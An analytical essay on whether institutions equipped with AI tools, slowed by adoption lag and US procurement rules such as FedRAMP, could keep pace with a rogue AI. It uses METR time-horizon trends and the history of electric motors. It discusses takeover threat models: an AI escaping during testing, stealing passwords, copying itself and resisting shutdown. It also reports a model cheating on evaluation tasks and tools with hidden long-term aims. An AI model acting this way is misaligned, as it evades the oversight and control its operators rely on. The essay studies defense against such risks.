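# Adoption lag and whether institutions equipped with AI can keep pace with autonomous AI

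## Why a rogue AI would face people equipped with AI

Adoption lag is the time between a capability existing and an institution using it in its work. It is one part of diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or a government, which includes the reorganising people have to do before the technology is much use to them. Adoption lag matters to the debate over AI risk because an AI system might become a rogue AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not authorise and that none of them control. A rogue AI would have to get past companies, banks, armies, ministries and grid operators that use AI themselves. How well their AI protects them depends on how good it is, how out of date it has become, and how quickly they can act on what it finds.

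People facing a rogue AI would have AI tools, meaning AI systems that they direct and whose output they can check, either because the systems share their aims (aligned systems) or because people restrict and watch them (controlled systems). Some of those tools might come from the same developer and the same year as the rogue. This makes their situation different from that of chimpanzees, which had no human-level tools when humans became more intelligent than they were. People often overlook this difference when they argue that more intelligent machines would dominate humans as humans dominate chimpanzees.

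### Humans with tools as the yardstick

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that human-level capability is a moving target, and that an advanced AI should be compared with a human who has state-of-the-art AI and other tools. This is one of many gaps she sees in the standard argument for existential risk from AI. For example, an AI agent that made pictures would far outperform an artist from 2015, but by late 2022 people had image generators, and the agent might be only slightly faster than people using them. If people keep getting tool versions of each new capability, she thinks it is unclear whether agents will ever have an overwhelming advantage at important tasks.

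She concludes that a smaller gap puts less pressure on people to hand over control, so that any loss of control comes more slowly and leaves time for remedies such as subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at an economic disadvantage. She does not claim that people with tools would beat AI systems.

This argument rests on the view that people get much of their power from the knowledge and coordination they inherit. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can have drinks sent from across the oceans. She also notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that John von Neumann's arrival did not drastically shorten it. An AI somewhat smarter than one person is therefore unlikely to outdo a whole society. Grace allows that a large set of AI systems might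 together outmatch a large number of people, and she guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing shared information and at coordinating. This part of her case is therefore much weaker for thousands of copies working together than for a single AI.

She also grants the agent three advantages over a person with a tool. First, there may be no equivalent tool, for instance because training a system to that level always produces an agent. Second, an agent knows the final goal and can fit each intermediate choice to it, whereas a tool handles only its piece of the problem. Third, a built-in ability is smoother to use than an external one. Somebody who multiplies quickly in their head does it more often than somebody who has to get out a calculator.

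Grace thinks the missing tool and the knowledge of the final goal may or may not matter much. She thinks the smoother interface matters mostly for brief, fast, unimportant tasks, since nobody making a large financial decision minds the few seconds that a calculator takes. This seems right about calculators but less obviously right about AI tools that misunderstand instructions or need their work checked, because the extra work of using them grows with the job. The person may even be the weak part of the pair. In chess, a human partner no longer improves on the program alone, and experiments on people working with AI offer evidence about how far the same is true elsewhere.

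Grace also argues that a lack of trust puts the agent at a disadvantage. People do not understand AI systems well enough to know their values or predict their behavior. A slightly misaligned system is worth less because it does the job less well, and even a perfectly aligned one is worth less if nobody can verify that it is aligned, because employers must allow for the chance that it isn't. So where trustworthiness matters, employers will often give the work to people with simpler tools.

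Distrust of AI would slow a rogue AI that needed people to hand it responsibility, but people also distrust the AI an institution might use to defend itself. Trust friction is the delay or loss of use that results when the buyer, the supplier or the public does not trust the tool or one another. A hospital that bars every AI system from its network because it cannot vet any of them may keep out a rogue AI, but it also keeps out AI that could help defend the network.

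Grace makes a further major concession. Even if her argument holds, she expects agents to have substantial advantages at "rapid interaction with humans, and responding to rapidly evolving strategic situations", while tool AI does most of the big one-off tasks such as advanced science. People would have time to consult their tools if an AI gathered influence over years, but not if it broke into a data centre over a weekend, and many of the scenarios that worry people are closer to the second case.

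### People with short-term AIs against a long-term AI

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman classify AI systems by how long-term their goals are. A short-term system makes a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software, a bridge design, or a scientific paper. A long-term system pursues a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has played out, as does a person who runs a company or a country. Barak and Edelman argue that the contest that matters is between humans aided by short-term AIs and a long-term AI, which may have short-term components of its own. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run and staffed entirely by AI.

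They expect the all-AI firm to have no decisive edge, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy. The world is so chaotic that, beyond some point in the future, even a very able forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb, so elaborate plans of moves and countermoves lose their value. As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored lower, about 0.85 above the mean, but earned three times as much.

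The Swedish figures show that societies do not pick their leaders by test score, but they cover only the human range and cannot show what a mind well outside it could do with a company. Chaos does not settle the matter either. One reader of the essay pointed out that two forecasters of unequal ability will do equally well at very easy predictions and about equally badly at hopeless ones, and that the better forecaster has the largest advantage in between. A plan to seize control of something might take weeks or months, and predictions over that period could easily fall in the middle range.

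Later evidence supports the essay only in part. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, had had very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings. That is no longer true. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) credits the method with driving gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But the same article reports a result closer to what Barak and Edelman expected, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, AI is strongest where someone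 can grade the work soon after it is done, though this may not last.

Barak and Edelman's essay describes the short-term AI systems that would help people as machines that "cannot by design have any long-term goals". The most serious objection came from a reader in the comments, who argued that developers who select a system for success at short-term tasks may unintentionally get an agent with long-term aims that performs the tasks as a means to its own ends. Evolution similarly selected for reproduction but produced creatures that want many other things. Barak called this a very interesting technical question and proposed defining a strategy as purely long-term if it can't be explained by progress on any combination of short-term measures. However, this definition doesn't give a buyer a way to inspect a particular system.

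If the reply is correct, giving an institution more AI assistants could make it more exposed, since each one might side with the rogue AI. Some trust friction would also be useful, because some of the months an institution spends vetting assistants would protect it, provided that vetting can detect hidden aims at all.

### Current, trusted and in use

Barak and Edelman write that "humans can and will use all the tools at their disposal". Most of the reassurance depends on "will", the assumption that people will actually use these tools. Barak makes the same assumption in the discussion below the essay, where he expects hacking to remain a game of cat and mouse in which AI helps attackers find unknown flaws to exploit and helps defenders find them to fix. Grace gives a courtroom version, in which "incredible virtual prosecutors meet incredible virtual defense attorneys" and everything is as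 it was. That is true only if both offices get their software at about the same time. If the public defender has to wait for next year's budget, the outcome changes, most of all in contests like these, where the value of a given level of skill depends on the opponent's skill.

The comparison with humans who have AI tools rests on an unstated assumption that the tools are current, trusted and in use. Any one of these conditions can fail on its own. A developer may withhold its best frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time) for months, so even the most eager customers are behind. An agency may have a contract for a current model but forbid its staff to show it anything sensitive. Staff may have permission and a licence but carry on as before because nobody has changed the procedure the tool was supposed to improve. Large institutions also buy through a procurement cycle, which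 runs from a stated need through a budget, a competition, a contract and a security approval to deployment, and a model can become outdated at any of those stages.

Adoption lag differs from response time, which is how long an institution needs to notice a threat, decide and act with the tools it already has. A bank might run this month's best model and still need nine days to get three committees to agree to disconnect a server. A small utility might run two-year-old software but have an engineer with the authority to disconnect a server at once. Buying new tools sooner would help the utility but do very little for the bank. Response time also includes installing fixes. A company's AI might find a software flaw in minutes, but the company would stay unprotected if it then took six weeks to install the patch that removes the flaw.

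Grace's point about a moving target concerns adoption lag, while her concession about fast-moving situations concerns response time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete successfully. Institutions can be slower still, because people often have to meet before they act.

### What a lag costs

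Quantifying adoption lag requires a measure of capability that grows at a known rate. The usual choice is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from length. With t for the human time, h for the horizon and b for the steepness of the curve, the prediction is

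P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

which equals one half when t = h. The horizon is a measure of difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon does not work for two hours and then stop.

METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January on a larger suite of 228 tasks. For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 131 days, or about 4.3 months (confidence interval 107 to 161 days). The doubling time is 196 days when measured since 2019 and 89 days when measured since 2024. Newsroom America's coverage of METR's November update gives a doubling time of four months on the earlier chart, so four months is a reasonable round figure. It also reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

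Now suppose that a capability measure doubles every D months and that an institution always works with what was the best available L months ago. The frontier has gone through L/D doublings in the meantime, so the frontier exceeds the institution's tools by a factor of

2^(L/D)

With D = 4, a lag of three months leaves a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7. A lag of 18 months leaves 2^4.5, or about 23. The answer for the long lag is very sensitive to D:

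| Doubling time | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 1.4 | 7 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 1.6 | 18 |
| 4 months (round figure) | 1.7 | 23 |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 2.0 | 73 |

Within the confidence interval on the 131-day estimate alone, the 18-month gap ranges from about 11 to about 35. The choice of trend hardly matters for an institution that renews its tools every three months, but it matters a great deal for one with an 18-month procurement cycle. The slow institution can also fall further behind without getting any slower. If D shrinks from 196 days to 89, the same 18-month lag produces a gap ten times as large.

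The same formula gives the longest lag an institution can tolerate. If the institution can cope with an opponent whose horizon is F times that of its own tools, its lag L must stay below D × log2(F), where D is the doubling time. If F is four, the limit is two doublings, which is eight months at the rounded doubling time of four months.

All of this assumes that the rogue AI is at the frontier, but it may instead be a copy of an open-weight model, one whose parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Such a model might be well behind the best. The gap between the institution and the rogue AI is then the difference between their lags. If the rogue AI runs on a model six months old and the institution is 18 months behind, the gap is 12 months, or a factor of 8. Such a gap is called a lead, the number of months of progress by which one actor's best AI is ahead of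 another's. A six-month lead is a factor of about 2.8, and forecasters dispute whether defenders could survive it.

### Why 23 times the task length is not 23 times the power

The logistic curve shows part of the reason. If an institution's tool has a horizon of one hour, a rogue AI has a horizon of 23 hours, and b is 1 for simplicity, the tool succeeds on a five-minute task 92% of the time and the rogue AI more than 99%. On a five-hour task, the tool succeeds 17% of the time and the rogue AI 82%. The ratio between their success rates approaches 23 only on tasks so long that both nearly always fail. For most of the small jobs that make up a security team's day, the older tool is nearly as good.

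Multiplying a time horizon by a given factor also doesn't always represent the same gain in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. If this is right, time horizons can rank two models but cannot show how many times better one is than the other.

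Measurements of AI time horizons are also uncertain. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some of its tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust. Changing the scoring rule moved the horizon by about as much as 18 months of lag would. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

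The formula avoids some of this because it uses only the rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, both sides' horizons double and the ratio between them stays the same. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

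AI capabilities can grow unevenly even when the long-run trend is smooth. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours for the latter. A doubling time of 131 days predicts growth by a factor of 1.5 over those months, but the point estimates grew by a factor of 2.4. An institution that did not adopt the new release fell further behind than its lag in months would suggest.

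METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the same models was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. One objection Naam lists is that some of the real tasks may be impossible, which would lower the internal figures. But if he is even roughly right, D is longer for messy work than for benchmarks, and each month of lag leaves institutions less far behind. A rogue AI would also have plenty of messy work to do.

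Power depends on money, allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness as well as skill at tasks, as Grace points out, and a rogue AI would probably start out short of most of these. An institution with older tools would still own its buildings and bank accounts and control the off switch. Grace also notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. That is little evidence that cognitive ability outweighs everything else, though it too covers only the human range.

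None of this limits how much a 23-fold gap could matter. A single flaw may be enough to get into a network. If the rogue's model can find that flaw and the defender's cannot, the rogue may get in even though the defender's model succeeds at 92% of five-minute tasks.

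## Electric motors in factories and the slow spread of useful technology

The electric motor is the standard historical example of a useful technology whose benefits took decades to arrive. American manufacturers first drove machinery with electricity in about 1883, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers at first did so little for measured productivity, and other writers now use it to predict how quickly AI will change the economy. If AI spreads as slowly as motors did, many of the institutions that would have to resist a rogue AI will have old tools or use new ones badly.

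### One large motor in place of the steam engine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructs the change to electric motors from the reports of engineers who lived through it. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

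The first factories to electrify kept their existing machinery and replaced only the engine that drove it. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the mill floor stayed the same.

Some manufacturers then tried group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. They could switch off idle departments, and typically saved 20 to 25% of their coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% saving cut the total by at most about 0.75%.

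The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. It usually cost somewhat more to install, partly because the motors needed five to seven times as much capacity in total, but managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move one without disturbing the rest, and run cranes through the space where the shafts had hung. An engineering professor who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 said that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Satisfied customers may have been the most likely to report, but even a quarter of that gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

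By 1904 most observers expected that nearly all large tools would eventually use unit drive. But group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine used electricity to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

### New buildings, layouts and skills

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899 and 25% in 1909. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. From 1919 to 1929, manufacturing output grew more than 5 percentage points a year faster than the capital and labour used. Over the previous three decades, the gap was less than 1 percentage point a year.

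David and Wright attribute some of the delay to the electricity supply. Power became much cheaper in real terms only after 1914 to 1917, when large central stations overtook the generators in individual plants. But they think adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because of existing factories. An owner with a serviceable building full of shafts and belts would lose money by scrapping it. When investment picked up in the 1920s, firms built single-storey plants with lighter walls, which no longer had to support the shafting, and laid them out in a line so that materials moved straight through.

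Electrified factories also needed different workers. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. Employers raised their hiring standards and tried to keep people longer, because one unreliable worker could disrupt an integrated production line. They favoured high school graduates, more for their ability to learn a succession of new routines than for any particular skill. The boom of the 1920s therefore had at least two causes, the electric motor and these changes in labour.

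Britain started later but caught up fast. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright attribute this to a follower's ability to copy a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Similarly, the first bank to rebuild its security work around AI may need years of trial and error, while later ones could copy the result.

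David and Wright think the early disappointment with computers proved little, but they also warn against using the curve for motors to predict the future path of computers, because that path depends on decisions people have yet to make. The same warning applies to AI.

### How long other technologies took

Electrification was not unusually slow for its time. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average of 45 years from invention to adoption for 15 technologies in 166 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) built on this work with 31 technologies in 139 countries and estimated an average of 41 years.

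Economists who use this method infer the date of arrival from the growth that followed it. Use of a technology rises steeply at first and then flattens. If y is the logarithm of the amount of use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, a simple version of the curve is

y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

A country whose curve is still bending long after the invention probably started late, so it gets a large D. The constant a measures how heavily the country uses the technology once it arrives. Fink and colleagues considered the estimates plausible and precise for only 57% of country-technology pairs, and their averages leave out the rest.

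Lags have become shorter, though not for everything:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The figure for 4G overstates the improvement. Fink and colleagues counted the people within reach of a 4G network, whether or not they used it. A technology launched in 2009 also hasn't existed long enough to show a 40-year lag. In advanced economies, the long-run trend implies that a technology invented a century later arrives in about half the time, a much gentler decline than the bottom of the table suggests.

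These lags are also for whole countries, and a typical hospital or water company may start using a technology years after the first firms in its country do. With AI, even a two-year lag would leave the institution's tools behind the frontier by a factor of 64, because two years is six doublings at the rounded doubling time of four months.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor think there is time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI could transform society as much as electricity did, but that the change would take decades. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion through society may require new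 laws and new kinds of firms. A sudden improvement in the models does not remove the limits on the later stages.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find that adoption is slowest where mistakes are costly. In earlier work, they had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used modern methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which isn't known until after a prediction would have been useful.

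Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society will have time to adapt and that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks. They use "resilience" to mean the ability to respond to unforeseen harms, as opposed to trying to predict or prevent every one. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank summarize the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". Promoting diffusion would help institutions facing a rogue AI by getting tools to defenders sooner.

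Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later distinguished deployment from diffusion in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. They also explained that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. Slow diffusion supports their economic forecast, while their safety case rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI without first ensuring that it shares their aims. A reader could therefore accept everything they write about factories and still worry about a rogue AI.

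They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeats that the framework holds unless a discontinuity of this kind makes future effects unlike past ones. Even then, he expects outside limits to remain, because a smarter AI would still have to wait for clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years.

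In the same talk he says that adaptation, the slowest stage, has barely begun even in software engineering. He estimates that before AI, writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI eliminated that third and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. Coal savings had a similarly limited effect on the cost of cloth, though coal was only 3% of that cost, a much smaller share than a third.

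### Firms that have AI and firms that have reorganised

Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20% of American businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Between 20 and 23% expected to use it within six months. Businesses have become fairly good at this forecast. Just over 21% used AI in the second quarter of 2026, close to what firms had predicted in late 2025, according to TechInformed's (2026) report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper.

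Comparisons with earlier years need care because the Census Bureau broadened its survey question in November 2025. It had asked about AI used in "producing goods or services" and now asks about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The broader question does not explain all the growth, however. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year before the change. It also cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work, more than twice the share of firms.

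A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), explains some of that difference. It found that 18% of firms use AI, but most firms are small, and the figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Between 50 and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI. The big banks and technology companies that a rogue AI might have to get past are therefore well ahead of the average business in adopting it.

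A firm can use AI without reorganising around it, and on this point the paper supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds use it only to assist people with tasks, and only 2% of firms report that it has reduced employment. Many of these firms may be at the same stage as the Taftville mill, which had a new source of power but kept its old arrangement of work. But job cuts are an imperfect sign of reorganisation, because a firm can redesign its work and keep all its staff.

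The speed of the spread is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that Americans used generative AI in 0.5 to 3.5% of their working hours in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Electric motors took 16 years to reach just under 5% of factory power. The comparison is loose because hours and horsepower are different units, but it doesn't support the idea that AI is spreading as slowly as motors did.

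None of these surveys measures how old a firm's AI is or whether its security staff can act on what the AI finds. A firm that uses last year's chatbot to write advertisements counts as a user. Government agencies also face purchasing rules that slow adoption, but a threat can speed it up, as wartime drone purchases show.

### Who has to reorganise

Most of these delays came from having to change existing organisations. Owners did not want to write off old plants, workers had to learn new routines, and each industry had to experiment for itself. A rogue AI would have no old plant to replace and no staff to retrain. If its copies could share what they learned, each one would not have to learn the same lesson separately. It would be like a 1920s manufacturer building a factory on an empty site while its competitors still powered their machines with overhead belts.

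The main objection to taking comfort from slow diffusion is that the limits on adoption apply to whoever has to reorganise people, so they may slow defending institutions much more than an AI that acts on its own abilities. If an 18-month lag affects only the institution, the institution faces the full 23-fold gap.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on safety-critical work strengthens the objection. Hospitals and grid operators have good reasons to test a tool for years before they let it disconnect equipment, but an attacker doesn't need to validate anything. They also hold that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, which fits a faulty sepsis predictor much better than an AI that escapes during testing and does damage before anybody has adopted it.

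The reply is that a rogue AI needs things that other people control. It has to run on somebody's computers, pay for what it can't steal, and get into accounts, laboratories or factories. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Institutions are slow to trust AI with access, which delays a rogue AI as well as a useful one. Most firms that use AI use it only to assist people, so there may be few places where a rogue AI would already be in charge of anything important.

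Unreliability would also hamper a rogue AI. Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 independent steps without error only 36% of the time. It can try again where failure has no consequences, but a failed bank transfer may alert the bank.

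This reply is much stronger for some AI plans than for others. An AI that wanted to run an economy would need the kind of cooperation that took factories 40 years to work out. But one that wanted to copy itself or shut down a network might need only one way in, and it could steal a password without anyone's approval. Institutions also don't always grant access slowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers in some firms use AI without any formal decision by the firm to adopt it. As firms give AI systems more authority to benefit from them, a rogue AI would have access to more.

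Anyone defending Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance would have to show that the barriers stop an AI that is trying to get around them, and that competition won't lead institutions to lower them. It would also help to show that defenders can change one critical function quickly without rebuilding the whole organisation. Printers and textile mills offer some precedent. They adopted electric motors early because clean, steady power was valuable to them even with the old factory layout.

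People who raise this objection would have to show that an AI can get from a realistic starting point to serious harm without institutions' willing help. Besides breaking into a network, the AI would have to obtain money and computing power, and keep operating despite attempts to shut it down once people noticed it.

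## How US civilian agencies buy and approve AI

A small company can start using a new AI product the day it goes on sale, but a US civilian agency first has to complete a procurement cycle, which can take years. Some of these agencies would matter a great deal in a crisis caused by a rogue AI, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests AI models. The armed forces buy under separate rules.

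### From a stated need to daily use

Suppose an agency's security office wants an AI product that searches network logs for signs of a break-in, and the supplier has never sold to the government. The office has to write down what it needs and then judge the proposals it receives. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 44 AI contracts and agreements. Officials told GAO that they had trouble getting technical experts to evaluate proposals and that AI costs were hard to understand. GAO also found that agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from these purchases, according to the trade news site FedScoop, so the next office to buy AI may repeat the same mistakes.

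The office also needs money, and the budget process begins a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings. An agency therefore has to predict what AI will do and cost long before it can buy any. A need that arises just after one year's process has begun may have to wait for the next, which could add up to a year. The Technology Modernization Fund offers a way around this and has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies. But applicants have to write detailed multiyear plans and are generally expected to repay the money, and Congress let the fund's authority lapse for two months before renewing it.

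Most commercial AI runs on the supplier's servers, so it also has to go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses the security of cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result. According to FedRAMP (2025), a new supplier in late 2024 could expect the whole process to take two to three years, provided it found an agency to sponsor it. The final review alone took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, all had trouble buying generative AI because of the wait for FedRAMP.

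After FedRAMP approves a product, an official at the agency still has to accept the risk of using it there, a decision known as an authority to operate. A-LIGN's *The FedRAMP 2026 Consolidated Rules*, a guide from a firm that assesses suppliers, stresses that the two decisions are separate. The authority to operate rests on an assessment at one point in time, and a major change to the product usually triggers another. This process suited software that changed once a year better than it suits products that change more often.

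Since April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has required agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying "high-impact" AI, such as a system that decides who gets a benefit. A tool that searches logs might not need one, but a tool that screens disability claims probably would. If the agency wants to collect feedback from the public through a survey or form, it may need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and Brookings says that approval takes six to nine months.

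Finally, staff need training and permission to use AI. NASA officials told GAO that training material was hard to keep up to date because the technology changed so fast. When GAO reported in 2025, GSA and the Department of Homeland Security let staff use commercial generative AI only with public information. Under a rule like that, the security office could not use its new tool on its logs, which are not public.

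### Adding up the delays

The totals below include only the budget process and FedRAMP. The real wait is longer because it also includes the competition, the contract award, the agency's own authorisation and training, which vary by purchase.

| Route for a new supplier | Months | Frontier releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Old FedRAMP process, started after the budget process | 42 to 54 | 17 to 22 |
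| Old FedRAMP process, alongside the budget process | 24 to 36 | 10 to 14 |
| Faster FedRAMP process, alongside the budget process | 18 | 7 |

The last column assumes a release every two and a half months, the interval between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. This is only one interval from one developer. An agency would probably see more releases, because several developers are at the frontier.

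Agencies can often overlap the steps. Edwards (2026) reports in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* that VA has told suppliers they don't need FedRAMP certification to win a contract. The third row also uses FedRAMP's shorter final review, which fell to less than 30 days in 2025. Subtracting the old review time from the old total leaves roughly a year for finding a sponsor and preparing the paperwork. That year plus the new review fits within the 18-month budget process, so budgeting for a new purchase now takes longer than certification.

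After an 18-month wait, an agency may receive a newer model than the one the supplier offered at the start, since the supplier can replace the model during the wait, even several times. The agency still goes without the product for those 18 months. Once the agency has it, the age of the model depends on how quickly the supplier can change a service that FedRAMP has already approved.

Under FedRAMP's old rules, suppliers had to wait for approval of significant changes. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that this took 4 to 12 months. If each new model counted as a significant change, that delay would leave the agency behind by a factor of 2 to 8, at the rounded doubling time of four months. FedRAMP also admits that its requirements pushed suppliers into building separate government versions that were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. It has since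 started to let suppliers notify agencies of significant changes instead of waiting for approval.

An approved service can now stay fairly close to the frontier. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to government users through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already authorised (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). METR had reported its tests of one of these models in June, so government users probably waited only a month or two, which puts them behind the frontier by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.4. Getting the service approved took much longer. ChatGPT opened to the public in late 2022, but FedRAMP didn't add it to a priority list for AI services until September 2025.

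So the delay mainly affects agencies that need a product from a new supplier. That could be a serious problem in a crisis, when the most useful tool might come from a company that has never dealt with the government.

### What the reforms achieved by late 2026

FedRAMP approved just over 350 services in its first 13 years. It began fiscal year 2025 with a backlog of nearly 90 and planned to complete 50 authorisations, but it completed 144 and cleared the backlog. GSA (2025) says the time for an authorisation fell from more than a year to about five weeks, though this covers only FedRAMP's review, not the supplier's preparation.

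FedRAMP managed this by moving nearly all its staff to the backlog and changing the purpose of the final review. Reviewers stopped trying to eliminate all risk and concentrated on giving agencies enough information to judge the risk themselves. This division of labour is reasonable if agencies have people who can judge the risk. If they don't, they may take longer to grant an authority to operate, which would offset some of the time FedRAMP saved, or they may decide less carefully.

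The more ambitious reform is FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025. It drops the sponsor requirement and replaces much of the written description of a product's security with measurements, many of which software can collect automatically. FedRAMP (2026) describes four classes of certification. Class A is an entry level, and a supplier must start moving to a higher class within 12 months of getting its first federal customer. Classes B and C correspond to the old low and moderate levels, and Class D is for the most sensitive unclassified systems.

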